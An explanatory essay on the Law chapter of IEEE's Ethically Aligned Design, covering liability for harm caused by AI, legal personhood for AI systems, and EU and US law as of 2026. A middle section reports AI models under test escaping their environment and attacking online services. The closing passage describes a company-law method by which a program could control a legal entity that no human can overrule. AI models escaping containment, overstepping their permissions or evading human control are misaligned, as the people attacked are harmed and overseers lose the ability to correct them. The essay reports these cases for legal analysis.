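# The Law Chapter of IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design: Liability, Legal Status and the Use of AI in Legal Systems

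## What the Law chapter is and how it changed from 2016 to 2019

IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (EAD) is a set of non-binding recommendations for designing, operating and regulating AI systems and robots. IEEE published version 1 in December 2016, version 2 in December 2017 and the First Edition in 2019. Each contains a chapter on law. Between them, the three chapters cover who is responsible for harm when a machine has acted with some independence, whether such a machine should count as a legal person, and when courts and police may rely on one. The answers and some of the questions changed between versions, so a reference to IEEE's recommendations needs a date.

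### The initiative and its Law Committee

IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association that had over 420,000 members in more than 160 countries in 2019. Its standards-setting arm, the IEEE Standards Association, maintains about 1,900 technical standards, including Wi-Fi. A programme within that arm, the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, produced *Ethically Aligned Design* (EAD), with a separate committee of volunteers writing each chapter. Just over a hundred people worked on version 1, and most of them, according to IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), were from North America and Europe. By 2019 the initiative had more than a thousand participants on six continents.

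The 2019 Law Committee had 42 members, mostly practising lawyers and legal academics, with a few data scientists, policy researchers and students. Its chairs were John Casey, a corporate attorney at Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, and Nicolas Economou, chief executive of H5, a company that searches documents for litigants. Several members had already published on the questions before the committee. The only further reading Version 1 lists on liability for harm is *Robots Are People Too*, a book by John Frank Weaver, who was a member of the 2019 committee. The First Edition's discussion of legal status draws much of its support from articles by Matthew Scherer, who was also a member.

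A second H5 employee, the scientist Bruce Hedin, was a member. H5's involvement is relevant because the 2019 chapter uses document search as its example of AI that can outperform lawyers. The evidence for that example comes from trials that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran between 2006 and 2011, so it does not depend on H5's own claims.

### Terms

The 2019 edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* avoids the term "AI" where possible, on the grounds that it is vague, and uses "autonomous and intelligent systems" (A/IS) instead. Version 1 used "AI/AS". Under IEEE's working definition, a system is intelligent if it uses algorithms and data to deal with complex problems and can improve by evaluating its earlier decisions. It is autonomous within a given domain if it can still do its task when conditions in that domain change. A spam filter that learns from corrections would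 arguably qualify, as would a self-driving car. IEEE kept the definition broad so that its ethical recommendations would reach as many technologies as possible. Legislators have less freedom to define the term broadly, because a manufacturer must be able to tell from a statute whether it applies.

Accountability and liability are easy to confuse. Accountability means being able to identify the people responsible for an outcome and question them about it. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. If a judge imposes a long prison sentence partly because a flawed program scored the defendant as likely to reoffend, accountability requires finding out whether the mistake was made by the designer, whoever chose the data, the prosecutors who presented the score, or the judge. Even when that is clear, it might be that none of them is liable to compensate the defendant.

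EAD does not use "accountability" consistently. In the First Edition's list of general principles, it means that a system must "provide an unambiguous rationale for all decisions made", which is closer to explanation. The Law Committee used it for lines of responsibility among people, which is the sense that matters for law.

### Neither law nor standard

Versions 1 and 2 were drafts for discussion. Their proposals are labeled "candidate recommendations" because the committees were still weighing the options. IEEE released version 1 on 13 December 2016 and took comments until 6 March 2017. It received more than 200 pages of comments on version 1 and over 300 more on version 2, which it posted exactly as received apart from the font and spacing. In the part of version 1 on liability, the committee told readers that they could choose any or all of the items on its list, so quoting one of them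 as IEEE's recommendation overstates its status.

IEEE dropped the word "candidate" for the First Edition, saying that the community behind the document had now vetted it. Reviewers checked whether the chapters agreed with one another, whether each was mature enough, and whether the text fitted IEEE's existing policy statements. They also considered IEEE's need to stay neutral in areas where it might later become active. That last criterion may help explain why the 2019 Law chapter is so much more reserved than the 2016 version, though IEEE draws no such connection. The First Edition left out three chapters, on autonomous weapons, extended reality and the safety of highly capable AI, for what IEEE calls timing reasons.

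IEEE seems to back the First Edition as a contribution to debate while leaving each recommendation to the people who wrote it. A disclaimer on the front page attributes the views to the authors alone and warns that the official policies of IEEE and the authors' institutions may differ. A longer notice at the back adds that the text does not reflect the view of every contributor and that IEEE accepts no liability for damage from using any recommendation. Yet the Board of Governors of the Standards Association passed a resolution that "endorses and offers" the First Edition to businesses, governments and the public. The notice at the back describes the resolution in weaker terms, as commending the process and offering the work for consideration.

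EAD is also not a technical standard that a product can comply with. IEEE writes its standards through a separate formal procedure, and it has always described EAD as material that might feed into that procedure. In an endnote, the Law Committee described how norms usually become enforceable. Practices emerge in the market, a group agrees on the best of them, and some of those become standards that contracts, professional codes or legislation can enforce. Once enforcement makes an activity reliable enough, it can run at the scale of a whole society. By that account, the Law chapter is at about the second step, because it records what one group was willing to agree on. The committee also said it did not intend to give legal advice to lawyers, courts or police.

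### Three versions of the chapter

In version 1, the chapter is six pages long (89 to 94). Its introduction starts with the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whom to harm when some harm is unavoidable. The committee thought self-driving cars had made this an urgent legal matter. The introduction then names three areas of concern: governance and liability, societal impact, and the "human in the loop", meaning a person who supervises a system and can step in. The body is organized differently, around four issues: making systems verifiable, protecting individual rights when governments use AI, securing legal accountability for harm, and protecting the integrity of personal data.

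IEEE's first Law Committee asked for a great deal in those six pages. It said that AI systems should always be able to show the user the process that led to an action, though it conceded that nobody could yet meet this demand. It also said that lawmakers should consider testing and approval before new AI products reach the market, and that courts should under no circumstances leave decisions to AI, given its abilities at the time. For harm caused by AI, the committee listed options ranging from identity tags for AI agents to a compensation scheme modelled on the one for injured workers. It also suggested compulsory capital or insurance for "an AI system that could be held liable" for the damage it causes. Taken literally, that phrase assumes that a machine can owe a debt, which is a large part of being a legal person, but Version 1 does not discuss whether a machine should be one.

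For version 2, the IEEE initiative revised eight original chapters, including Law, and added five new ones. The Law chapter grew to sixteen pages (146 to 161), and the legal status of AI went "front and centre", as Robotics Law Journal (2018) reported, partly in response to comments on version 1. Outside events probably also contributed to this change. On 16 February 2017, while the comment period was still open, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, and that autumn the press reported that Estonia was considering a new legal status for AI. The First Edition cites both as evidence that governments had begun to take up the question.

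The Law chapter of the First Edition runs to 71 pages (211 to 281), including 18 pages of endnotes and five of acknowledgements. The first of its two parts, on the use of A/IS within legal systems, takes 41 pages. The second, on legal status, takes five pages and has only the last five of the chapter's 145 endnotes. The committee thanks 33 outside readers for comments on the first part, among them a US district judge, two Brazilian federal judges and the general counsel of Human Rights Watch, but thanks no outside readers for comments on the second.

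| Subject | Version 1 (2016) | First Edition (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm caused by AI in general | An issue of its own, with a menu of proposals | A topic within the part on legal status, with no compensation scheme |
| Government use of AI | All decisions affecting individual rights | Lawmaking, courts and law enforcement |
| Court decisions made by AI | Never, given current abilities | No prior position; conditions for trust |
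| Personal data | An issue of its own | No separate issue |
| Works and inventions made with AI | The human user is author or inventor | No consensus, for want of study |
| Legal status of A/IS | Absent | Second of two parts |

Between 2016 and 2019 the chapter grew longer and, on several points, narrower. Its scope shifted from any legal problem AI might cause to mainly the use of AI by judges, lawyers and police. The committee also replaced the ban on machine judgments with four principles that any use must satisfy: effectiveness, competence, accountability and transparency. IEEE presents this as a deliberate choice not to decide in advance where such systems belong. The committee did take a position on legal status, rejecting full personhood for the time being. Its recommendations on legal status omit the earlier proposals on compensation and insurance, and its recommendations on accountability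 cover only systems used in law. The 2016 draft therefore contains more of IEEE's ideas than the final text on who should pay when, for example, a delivery robot injures a pedestrian.

The First Edition's executive summary presents some points of law as far more certain than the Law chapter does. The summary lists several points as "clear", among them that A/IS should be subject to property law and that what such systems generate should, in general, enjoy legal protection. In the chapter, the committee treats property as one extreme in a range of possible models and asks governments to compare them. On intellectual property, the committee wrote that it had not studied the question enough to reach a consensus. Where the summary and the chapter disagree, the chapter is the better guide to what the lawyers had agreed.

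### What became of the document

The most tangible result of Ethically Aligned Design (EAD) is a family of technical standards. When version 1 appeared, IEEE had approved three projects to draft standards on ethical matters: P7000 on handling ethical concerns during design, P7001 on transparency and P7002 on data privacy. The First Edition lists fourteen, up to P7013. For eight of these, IEEE names the EAD committee that inspired the work, and it is never the Law Committee. P7001 is the closest to the Law Committee's concerns, but IEEE credits the General Principles Committee. As of 2026, IEEE plans an awareness campaign to "revitalise" the 7000 series. The word may mean that uptake has been slow, though IEEE gives no figures.

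Certification developed similarly. In 2019 IEEE had just launched a programme to design marks for transparency, accountability and the reduction of algorithmic bias. Its successor, CertifAIEd, uses IEEE's criteria for those three subjects and for privacy. According to ADMIN Magazine's *IEEE Offers Two AI Ethics Certifications*, one branch certifies individuals and the other certifies products, with laws such as the European Union's AI Act in mind. As of 2026, IEEE also licenses assessors, charging new ones $999 a year, and keeps a registry of assessed products. The IEEE Standards Association has reported 167 authorised assessors in 28 countries. Certification is voluntary. It may help a company show that it took care, but it does not determine whether the company is liable.

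No second edition has appeared, so the 2019 text remains the latest, and it predates the wide use of chatbots. The Law Committee expected a new edition, and in 2019 it deferred several subjects, including intellectual property, to future versions. The initiative now calls itself the Global Initiative 2.0, and its executive committee agreed on the new programme in 2023. IEEE's list of aims includes a report on AI governance, "toolkits" for industry and government, and possible standards for generative AI and large language models, but not a new edition of EAD. Smaller offshoots have appeared, including a series of papers for business. IEEE's own publications can mix up the versions. IEEE (2024) names EAD as a foundation of its white paper on AI in defence, but dates EAD to 2019 while linking to version 2.

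There is little evidence that governments or courts have used the chapter. IEEE says that policy processes around the world increasingly draw on the initiative's work, but it names no statute, regulation or judgment. The City of Vienna had a program certified under CertifAIEd, a scheme that grew out of the initiative, and a city official praises the scheme on IEEE's promotional page. However, Vienna used the certification criteria, not the Law chapter. The chapter did reach lawyers through Bloomberg Law's *Four Principles for the Trustworthy Adoption of AI in Legal Systems*, which presented the 2019 principles to practitioners and called the work behind them groundbreaking. This praise does not make the principles binding on judges, so a lawyer who relied on them in court would have to persuade the judge that their reasoning is sound.

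## Who answers for harm caused by an autonomous system

The 2016 Law Committee began by observing that most existing law assumes a human being makes the final decision. That assumption will fail more often as machines make more decisions. The committee asked lawyers in the AI industry to work out which laws would then stop functioning properly, but named none itself. The most likely candidates are the rules under which an injured person claims compensation.

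### How existing rules apply to machines

Suppose a delivery robot swerves onto a pavement and breaks a pedestrian's leg. To win a negligence claim, the pedestrian must show that someone owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused her injury. The claim depends largely on what the defendant could have foreseen. If the robot learned to steer from data, perhaps no engineer could have predicted the swerve, and everyone involved may have behaved reasonably. The robot cannot be negligent, because it owes no legal duties. The pedestrian may then have no one she can successfully sue.

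Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. Someone who keeps a tiger or blasts rock with dynamite generally pays for the harm that follows, however careful they were. To apply this rule to AI, legislators or judges must decide which systems are dangerous enough to qualify. They must also decide who pays, since a robot may have a designer, an owner and a separate firm that updates its software.

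Product liability makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products. In the European Union it is a form of strict liability, while American courts judge many design defects by a test close to negligence. Under both systems the claimant must prove a defect, which is harder to identify in a robot than in a kettle that explodes. A delivery robot that injures fewer people than human couriers do might not be defective. A robot might also be safe when it leaves the factory and learn dangerous behaviour later.

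In *Responsibility for AI*, Turner examines these regimes along with insurance, contract and criminal law, and finds that AI's ability to act unforeseeably causes difficulty in all of them. The difficulty is surely greatest in negligence, where foreseeability is part of the test.

### The options in version 1

The committee's list has seven items, six of which are relevant to harm. One of the six is that designers should not release an AI agent without an identity tag. Like a car's number plate, the tag would let a victim find out whom to approach, but it would not settle whether that person must pay. IEEE did not specify what the tag would contain or who would keep the register.

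Another option is compulsory capital or insurance. Without it, a company could place a risky system in a subsidiary with no assets, and a victim who won in court would collect nothing. The same item warns against businesses using AI to avoid liability. But its wording, like the phrase "liable AI" in the compensation proposal, makes the system itself the debtor. If victims could collect only the money set aside for the system, the company behind it would be safe from any larger claim, which the committee wanted to prevent. Requiring the operator to insure its own liability would avoid this problem.

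The committee also wanted companies to write policies on how their AI should be used, who is qualified to use it, what training operators need and what people can expect from it. It said that such policies would also protect manufacturers from lawsuits. That protection could go too far, because a manufacturer that issues a long enough list of warnings can blame almost any accident on an operator who missed one.

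The committee advised states not to assign liability automatically to the person who turns a system on. If anyone involved in operating it should be liable, it is more likely the person who oversees the system while it runs. This is sensible for a factory robot that a junior employee starts and an engineer supervises. It fits less well with the next recommendation, which would make human oversight compulsory only if a system's main purpose is to improve human performance or eliminate human error. The committee thought oversight would defeat the purpose of systems that exist for convenience, such as autonomous cars.

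The purpose of a product is a poor guide to how much supervision it needs. A car bought for convenience can kill people, while a program that corrects typing errors can do little damage. Convenience is not the car's only purpose either, since manufacturers also promote self-driving as a way to eliminate human error. Elsewhere in the chapter, the committee used a better criterion when it asked for more disclosure to users as the risk of physical or economic harm rises. There is a case for exempting the car from supervision, because a bored passenger is an unreliable safeguard and may serve mainly as someone to blame. But a car without an overseer also lacks the person the committee thought most likely to be liable, so the exemption is fair to victims only if the manufacturer, an insurer or a public scheme pays instead.

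The committee also proposes that national or international agencies test and approve systems before launch. Approval may prevent harm, but it doesn't compensate anyone, and a legislature must decide how it affects later claims. Matthew Scherer offered one answer in a 2016 article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. Under his proposal, an agency would certify AI systems whose makers chose to apply. Makers of certified systems would face only limited liability, while makers of uncertified ones would be strictly liable. The First Edition lists the article as further reading but doesn't take up the proposal.

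Version 2 repeated the liability options almost unchanged in 2017.

### What a payment scheme would change

The most developed option is a payment system modelled on workers' compensation, under which injured employees receive fixed benefits without having to prove that their employer was careless. Someone harmed by an AI would need only to show an actual loss and give reasonable proof that the AI caused it. In return, payments would be lower than a court might award.

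In an invented example of the trade-off, a victim has lost 100,000. A lawsuit has a 40% chance of recovering the full sum and costs the victim 30,000, win or lose. The victim has a 90% chance of qualifying for the scheme, which pays 60,000.

| | Lawsuit | Payment scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value to the victim | 40% × 100,000 − 30,000 = 10,000 | 90% × 60,000 = 54,000 |
| Expected payment by the developer | 40% × 100,000 = 40,000 | 90% × 60,000 = 54,000 |

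The victim is much better off under the scheme, and would prefer court only if the chance of winning were above 84%. The developer expects to pay 14,000 more under the scheme, but the table leaves out the developer's own legal costs. If defending the case costs more than 14,000, the scheme is cheaper for the developer too. The scheme also makes costs easier to plan for, which was the committee's argument to industry. The worst result of a single claim is 60,000 instead of 100,000, and a company with many claims can budget for them.

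Developers might also prefer lawsuits because a victim who faces a 60% chance of losing 30,000 may never sue, in which case the developer pays nothing.

The scheme's main advantage is that victims need not prove who was careless, or even which of several companies made the mistake. They may still struggle to prove that the AI caused their loss, for example when a doctor followed a program's advice but might have chosen the same treatment without it. The committee left open who would fund the scheme and whether victims would give up the right to sue. The funding method matters for safety because contributions based on each company's record would reward care, while a flat levy on all developers would charge careful and careless ones the same.

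### Why responsibility gets lost

By 2019 the committee had dropped the payment scheme and turned to the more basic problem that often nobody can say who was responsible. IEEE's First Edition gives two causes. One is opacity. When a system combines algorithms, code and data in complex ways, and may change as it learns, it is hard to trace an effect to its cause. The other is that responsibility is spread among designers, engineers, data analysts, quality controllers and operators.

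The committee relied on Scherer for its point about diffusion. He argued that the number of contributors will make it "difficult to identify the most responsible party or parties". Some of them may have written a component years before anyone conceived of the AI project that uses it, so blaming them for the eventual harm may seem unfair. Scherer's argument is strong where companies build on free, open-source software. It is much weaker where one company assembles the product and sells it under its own name, since the law can hold that company responsible and let it pursue its suppliers.

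The committee thought that the usual answer to who is accountable, "It's hard to say", amounts in practice to "no one" or "everyone". It recommends settling responsibility in advance and in writing. Designers should record where each component came from and specify the roles and potential liabilities of those who will run the system. Operators should document that they met their obligations. Contracts between suppliers and buyers should state who is responsible for which outcomes.

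An organisation that uses such systems might appoint an official to oversee them or set up a review board. A police department's board should include groups that represent defendants and crime victims. Everyone involved should keep records of decisions and tests and submit to audits in good faith.

These measures would help an investigator a good deal, but they are less useful to someone seeking compensation, partly because the committee wrote them only for systems in courts, law firms and police work. A contract between a supplier and a police force does not bind someone the police wrongly arrest. The committee also told operators to understand their potential liability while conceding that many questions of liability were unsettled, so even the most careful operator might be unable to determine its liability.

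The First Edition has no general rule on who must pay for harm caused by AI. Its closest recommendation is that governments require manufacturers and operators to comply with the laws of every jurisdiction in which a system "could operate". This is manageable for a tractor, but an AI agent with an internet connection could operate almost anywhere, so its developer would have to follow the law of nearly every country, including laws that conflict. A duty limited to places where the developer offers the system, or can reasonably expect it to act, would be more practical. Even then, each country's law would determine who pays and how much.

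### The law in December 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in rewriting those rules. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply it. The directive treats software and AI as products, with liability regardless of fault. Products put on the market before that date stay under the old rules, as Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) points out, so both sets of rules will apply for years.

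The directive addresses opacity through the rules of evidence. According to a European Parliament summary, claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but they can ask a court to order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect. If technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

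When responsibility is spread across several companies, makers of defective components are liable too, and a victim can recover the whole sum from any one of the liable companies. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer. The companies then have to sort out among themselves who was at fault, and the documented lines of responsibility from the First Edition would help them do that. They can divide the cost by contract, but they cannot use a contract to exclude or limit their liability to the victim, as the law firm Reed Smith notes.

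The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, psychological harm and damage to property or personal data, but it excludes companies and purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts it with the practice of the bank JPMorgan, which leaves losses from an AI agent with the customer. Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. A developer whose model behaved in a wholly new way will probably try it.

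National laws may also be late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Individuals generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so victims in Austria may have to rely on the older law for a time.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who must prove fault, through similar rules on disclosure and a presumption of causation. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 parliamentary debate in which Socialists and Greens asked for such rules again. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the AI Act works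 mainly through duties on companies and fines paid to public authorities, so it is at best a partial answer to how victims should be compensated.

Courts have meanwhile applied existing law to AI, with some success. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge did not find the company liable, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

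In August 2025 a Florida jury found a Tesla driver two thirds responsible and Tesla one third responsible for a fatal crash. The driver had bent down to look for a dropped phone while the Autopilot driving-assistance system was on. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. The verdict suggests that a jury can divide responsibility between a person and a manufacturer when the facts are available. But this driver was supposed to be supervising the car, so the verdict does not settle who is liable when nobody is supposed to supervise.

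### AI agents that left their tests

In mid-July 2026, two OpenAI models under test escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The developers had not anticipated this, according to *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (New Vision, 2026). OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) reports that OpenAI then disclosed breaches of several other services, though the only data known at that point to have been stolen were the answers to a benchmark test. The European Commission is looking into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

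Responsibility was less diffuse here than in the First Edition's examples, because the same company developed the models and ran the test. Good records would show who approved the set-up and who was watching, but they help only once someone knows whose records to check, and for days OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own test. The identity tags of 2016 seem more relevant to this case than anything in the 2019 chapter, though an agent that logs in with stolen credentials would appear under someone else's name.

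Several other remedies also fail. Approval before launch comes too late if testing causes the damage. Contract terms protect only the parties, and the target of a break-in usually isn't one. The new EU directive would not help a company in Hugging Face's position, because it compensates only individuals and exempts manufacturers that have not put the product on the market. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability law that covers testing and development, partly for this reason.

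American law is no clearer. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the Federal Trade Commission's powers or new legislation. The Act, the main federal law against hacking, generally requires intent, which is hard to prove if no employee wanted the agent to break in.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling the agents "rogue". Investigations by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were under way by November, and they warn that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour may end up helping the company defend itself. They would rather investigators look at how the company designed the environment and what its managers decided. The Law Committee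 took the same view in 2019 when it wrote that "blaming the algorithm" is no substitute for clear lines of responsibility. The argument is good because people chose how to contain the models, but a victim suing for negligence would still have to prove that those people chose carelessly.

Porcaro would spare the victim that burden by treating advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, like blasting, for which American law already imposes strict liability. The category fits because developers cannot fully remove the risk by taking care. But courts have mostly applied the doctrine to physical harm, and data theft causes none. Judges may consider such questions in a lawsuit against OpenAI over the attacks. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI as legally unsettled.

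All these proposals assume there is a company to sue. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, accepts that there is one in OpenAI's case but argues that corporate liability does not reach AI agents with no owner. Identity tags and compulsory insurance would lead law-abiding developers to release fewer such agents. Victims of the remaining agents could collect compensation only from a common fund or from assets the agent controlled, and whether an agent could have such assets depends on whether the law lets AI systems own property.

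## Whether an AI system should be a legal person

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold legal rights and duties. In general only a legal person can own property, so under current law an AI agent cannot own assets. The Law Committee treated the ability to sue and be sued as the core of "full" personhood, because it lets a person make binding agreements, enforce rights and answer for violating the rights of others. In 2019 the committee advised against giving AI systems this status "at this time".

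### What legal personhood means

Legal personhood is distinct from moral status, which a being has if its interests matter for its own sake. A company can sue even though it cannot suffer, and a dog's ability to suffer does not allow it to sue. Proof that an AI system was conscious would therefore not make it a legal person, and a legislature could grant a system personhood without believing that it felt anything.

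Legal agency, which means acting for someone else, differs from legal personhood. When a shop assistant sells a coat, the sale binds the shop rather than the assistant. Roman law let enslaved people make contracts for their owners although it did not treat them as persons. Software that buys shares for a customer does a similar job, but American law treats it as a tool and attributes the purchase to the customer.

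Legal personhood comes in degrees. A child can own a house but usually cannot make a binding contract to sell it, and a company can own property but cannot vote or marry. A legislature could let an AI system hold a compensation fund without giving it any other legal rights. The committee objected to full personhood but left open "legal rights short of full legal personhood".

### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

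The European Parliament made the idea famous in February 2017, when it passed a resolution asking the European Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a legal status for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots. These "electronic persons" would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution was not binding, and it also listed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund as options.

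The reaction was often hostile. A draft had appeared in 2016, shortly before the Brexit referendum, and British tabloids used it to make the EU look absurd, according to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should robots be granted the status of legal personhood?* (2017). Scholars had by then discussed the legal status of robots for about three decades, and Pagallo argues in *Apples, oranges, robots* that the resolution revived the debate and made it ideological. In 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter against electronic personhood, and the Commission never proposed it. Parliament changed course in October 2020, stating that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

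Version 2, which IEEE published ten months after the resolution, already declined to recommend personhood. Dent-Spargo (2018), in *Ethical Robot Design v.2*, attributed IEEE's new interest in legal status partly to machines becoming more humanlike, and gave the example of Sophia, a humanoid robot that Saudi Arabia had declared a citizen. Sophia is a poor example because there is no sign that citizenship let the robot own property or go to court. Liability is a better reason to consider personhood, and it was also Parliament's reason.

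### The First Edition's argument

The committee acknowledged that a legal person need not be human, since companies and government bodies are legal persons. But humans make up a company and normally control it, whereas an AI system is not made up of humans and may not be under anyone's control. If an autonomous system broke the law, a court might have nobody comparable to a company's directors to question.

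The committee inferred from this difference a risk of abuse, "possibly" by the systems and "certainly" by the people and companies that make or run them. Shareholders have long abused the corporate form, and electronic personhood would create the same opportunity. In a hypothetical case, a delivery company registers each of its robots as a person and gives each one 10,000 in funds. One robot causes an injury that costs 200,000 to treat. If only the robot is liable, the victim gets 10,000 and the company keeps the rest of its money.

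A company can already avoid much of the liability for its robots by putting them in a poorly funded subsidiary, so personhood would add less danger than the committee implied. It would still add some, because courts sometimes hold a parent company liable when it has used a subsidiary as a sham. They look for evidence that the parent controlled the subsidiary, and that evidence is harder to find the more independently a robot acts.

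The committee's next premise is that personhood would limit or remove human responsibility for what a system later decides. In its example, a burglar breaks a window with a hammer. The hammer's manufacturer is not liable for the damage because the burglar's decision to break the window is what lawyers call an intervening cause. Today, a robot that breaks a window is legally more like the hammer than the burglar. If the robot were a legal person, its own decision might count as the intervening cause, and its designers, developers and users would have less reason to make it safe.

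Legal personhood for AI systems could shield their makers from liability, but it need not. People usually remain liable for harm caused by someone else's decision if they should have foreseen that decision, as when an adult leaves a loaded gun with a child. Employees are legal persons, yet employers pay for much of the harm that employees do at work. A legislature could create electronic persons and keep their makers liable in the same way. But a victim who can sue the maker gains little from also being able to sue the robot. Personhood would help mainly when the maker is bankrupt or impossible to find, and then only if the robot has money.

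The committee also worried that one country's decision could bind others. EU member states generally have to recognise companies formed in another member state. If one state let a machine become a company, the rest might have to recognise it too, and none could try a different policy.

### The premise that carries the verdict

The formal recommendation is based on the immaturity of the technology, not on these dangers. IEEE argues that the technology "has not yet developed to the point" where full personhood would be legally or morally appropriate, and that granting it would therefore be unwise "even absent the consideration of any negative ramifications".

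The premise that AI systems lack an ability needed for legal personhood is the least developed part of the argument, because the committee did not say which ability was missing. If personhood means suing and being sued, no ability seems necessary, since a shell company with no staff can do both. The premise makes more sense if a legal person must take part in the legal system without human help, as the committee's word "autonomously" suggests. A shell company has people to act for it, but an AI system would have to instruct a lawyer and decide whether to settle by itself.

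No system could do this reliably in 2019. AI agents in 2026 can negotiate a purchase or draft a court filing, so an argument against personhood that relied only on the technology's immaturity would get weaker every year. The dangers the committee set aside are now the better argument. An agent that can negotiate a settlement may still have nothing to lose by breaking it, and its makers would still benefit if it could take the blame for them.

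### Alternatives to personhood

The committee asked governments to study several existing legal categories before creating a new one. It listed them with little comment, but they would lead to different results.

| Model | Existing rule | Difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The owner controls it and often answers for its use | Owners may not have made or foreseen the decision |
| Wild animals | The keeper pays even if careful | Too strict for a harmless program |
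| Pets and livestock | The keeper often pays only if the animal was known to be dangerous | The first victim may get nothing |
| Children | They can own property, and a guardian acts for them | Parents often pay only for their own poor supervision |
| Agency | An agent's authorised acts bind the person it represents | In American law an agent must itself be a person |
| New status | The legislature chooses the rights and duties | No experience to rely on |

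The animal rules have the advantage of already covering independent behaviour, since they make someone liable for a dog's bite even though nobody programmed the dog. But dogs don't sign leases or sell shares, so animal law doesn't cover a system that makes a bad bargain. Agency law would, if legislators dropped the requirement that an agent be a person. Using something like the animal rules for physical injury and agency rules for contracts seems more promising than relying on any single model.

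The executive summary's "clear" verdict for property law does not strictly contradict this list of options, because property law can apply alongside other rules, as it does with dogs. The committee thought treating AI systems as property would make it simpler to decide who is responsible for harm. But this approach fails to account for systems that make legally significant decisions on their own, and it would require new rules on ownership, possession and use by third parties.

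The need for new rules is a minor defect, since legislatures write them for every new kind of property. Independent decisions are also a smaller problem than they seem, at least for contracts. Under a 1999 uniform act that almost every American state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no human reviewed it. Treating AI systems as property is therefore a reasonable starting point for those that have an owner, but it doesn't help with those that have none.

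Whatever legal status AI systems have, the committee wanted governments and industry to identify the decisions that nobody should delegate to a machine, and to work out how to keep humans in control of them. It gave no examples of such decisions in this part of the chapter. Governments and industry can do this work without first settling the question of legal status, which makes the recommendation more useful than most of those around it.

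### When to reopen the question

The words "at this time" imply that the answer could change, and the committee described three developments that might change it. If systems "displayed self-awareness and consciousness", for example, it might be appropriate to ask whether they deserve a status on a par with humans. Displaying these traits is a low bar, because a chatbot trained on human writing can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any. The committee proposed no test for telling whether a system has the traits it displays.

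Another condition is a legal order in which human rights and dignity are no longer the main guiding principle. Full personhood for machines would then be less radical, but that is hardly a reason to grant it, and nobody who shares the committee's values would want such a legal order.

Last, the committee thought that electronic persons would be no more dangerous than companies if people could easily predict and control what AI systems do. Such control would remove an objection to making the systems legal persons, but it wouldn't be a reason to do so. The better an operator can control a system, the easier it is to hold the operator responsible, and the less need there is for the system to be a legal person.

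The condition about consciousness also conflicts with the committee's closing advice that the interest of humanity, "and not the interests of the autonomous systems themselves", must guide any decision. If a system were conscious, its interests would be the main reason to reconsider its status. A government that followed the advice literally would reopen the question because the system was conscious, but would then have to disregard the system's interests. The committee may have meant the advice only for systems that are not conscious, but it did not say so. IEEE's general principles, elsewhere in the First Edition, are firmer: AI systems should always be subordinate to human judgment, and for the foreseeable future they should not have rights equal to human rights.

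The committee did not explore protecting AI systems the way the law protects animals. Statutes against cruelty protect animals for their own sake without making them legal persons. If a legislature became convinced that some AI systems could suffer, it could likewise forbid mistreating them without allowing them to own property or sue.

### The company-law loophole

Software may be able to get most of the benefits of legal personhood without new legislation. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, described a way to do this in a 2015 article in the *Stanford Technology Law Review*. His method uses a limited liability company, a business whose members set most of its rules in an operating agreement.

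A person forms a company and becomes its only member. The operating agreement states that the company will do whatever a particular program decides and will continue to exist without members. The founder transfers money to the company and leaves. The company is still a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts and sue. The program is not a legal person, but it controls the company, and no human has a legal right to overrule it.

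The weak point in Bayern's argument is the company without members. Under a widely used model statute, a limited liability company dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can replace. A court might well disagree, since the legislators surely did not have ownerless software in mind. Banks would be another obstacle because they must identify the people behind a corporate customer.

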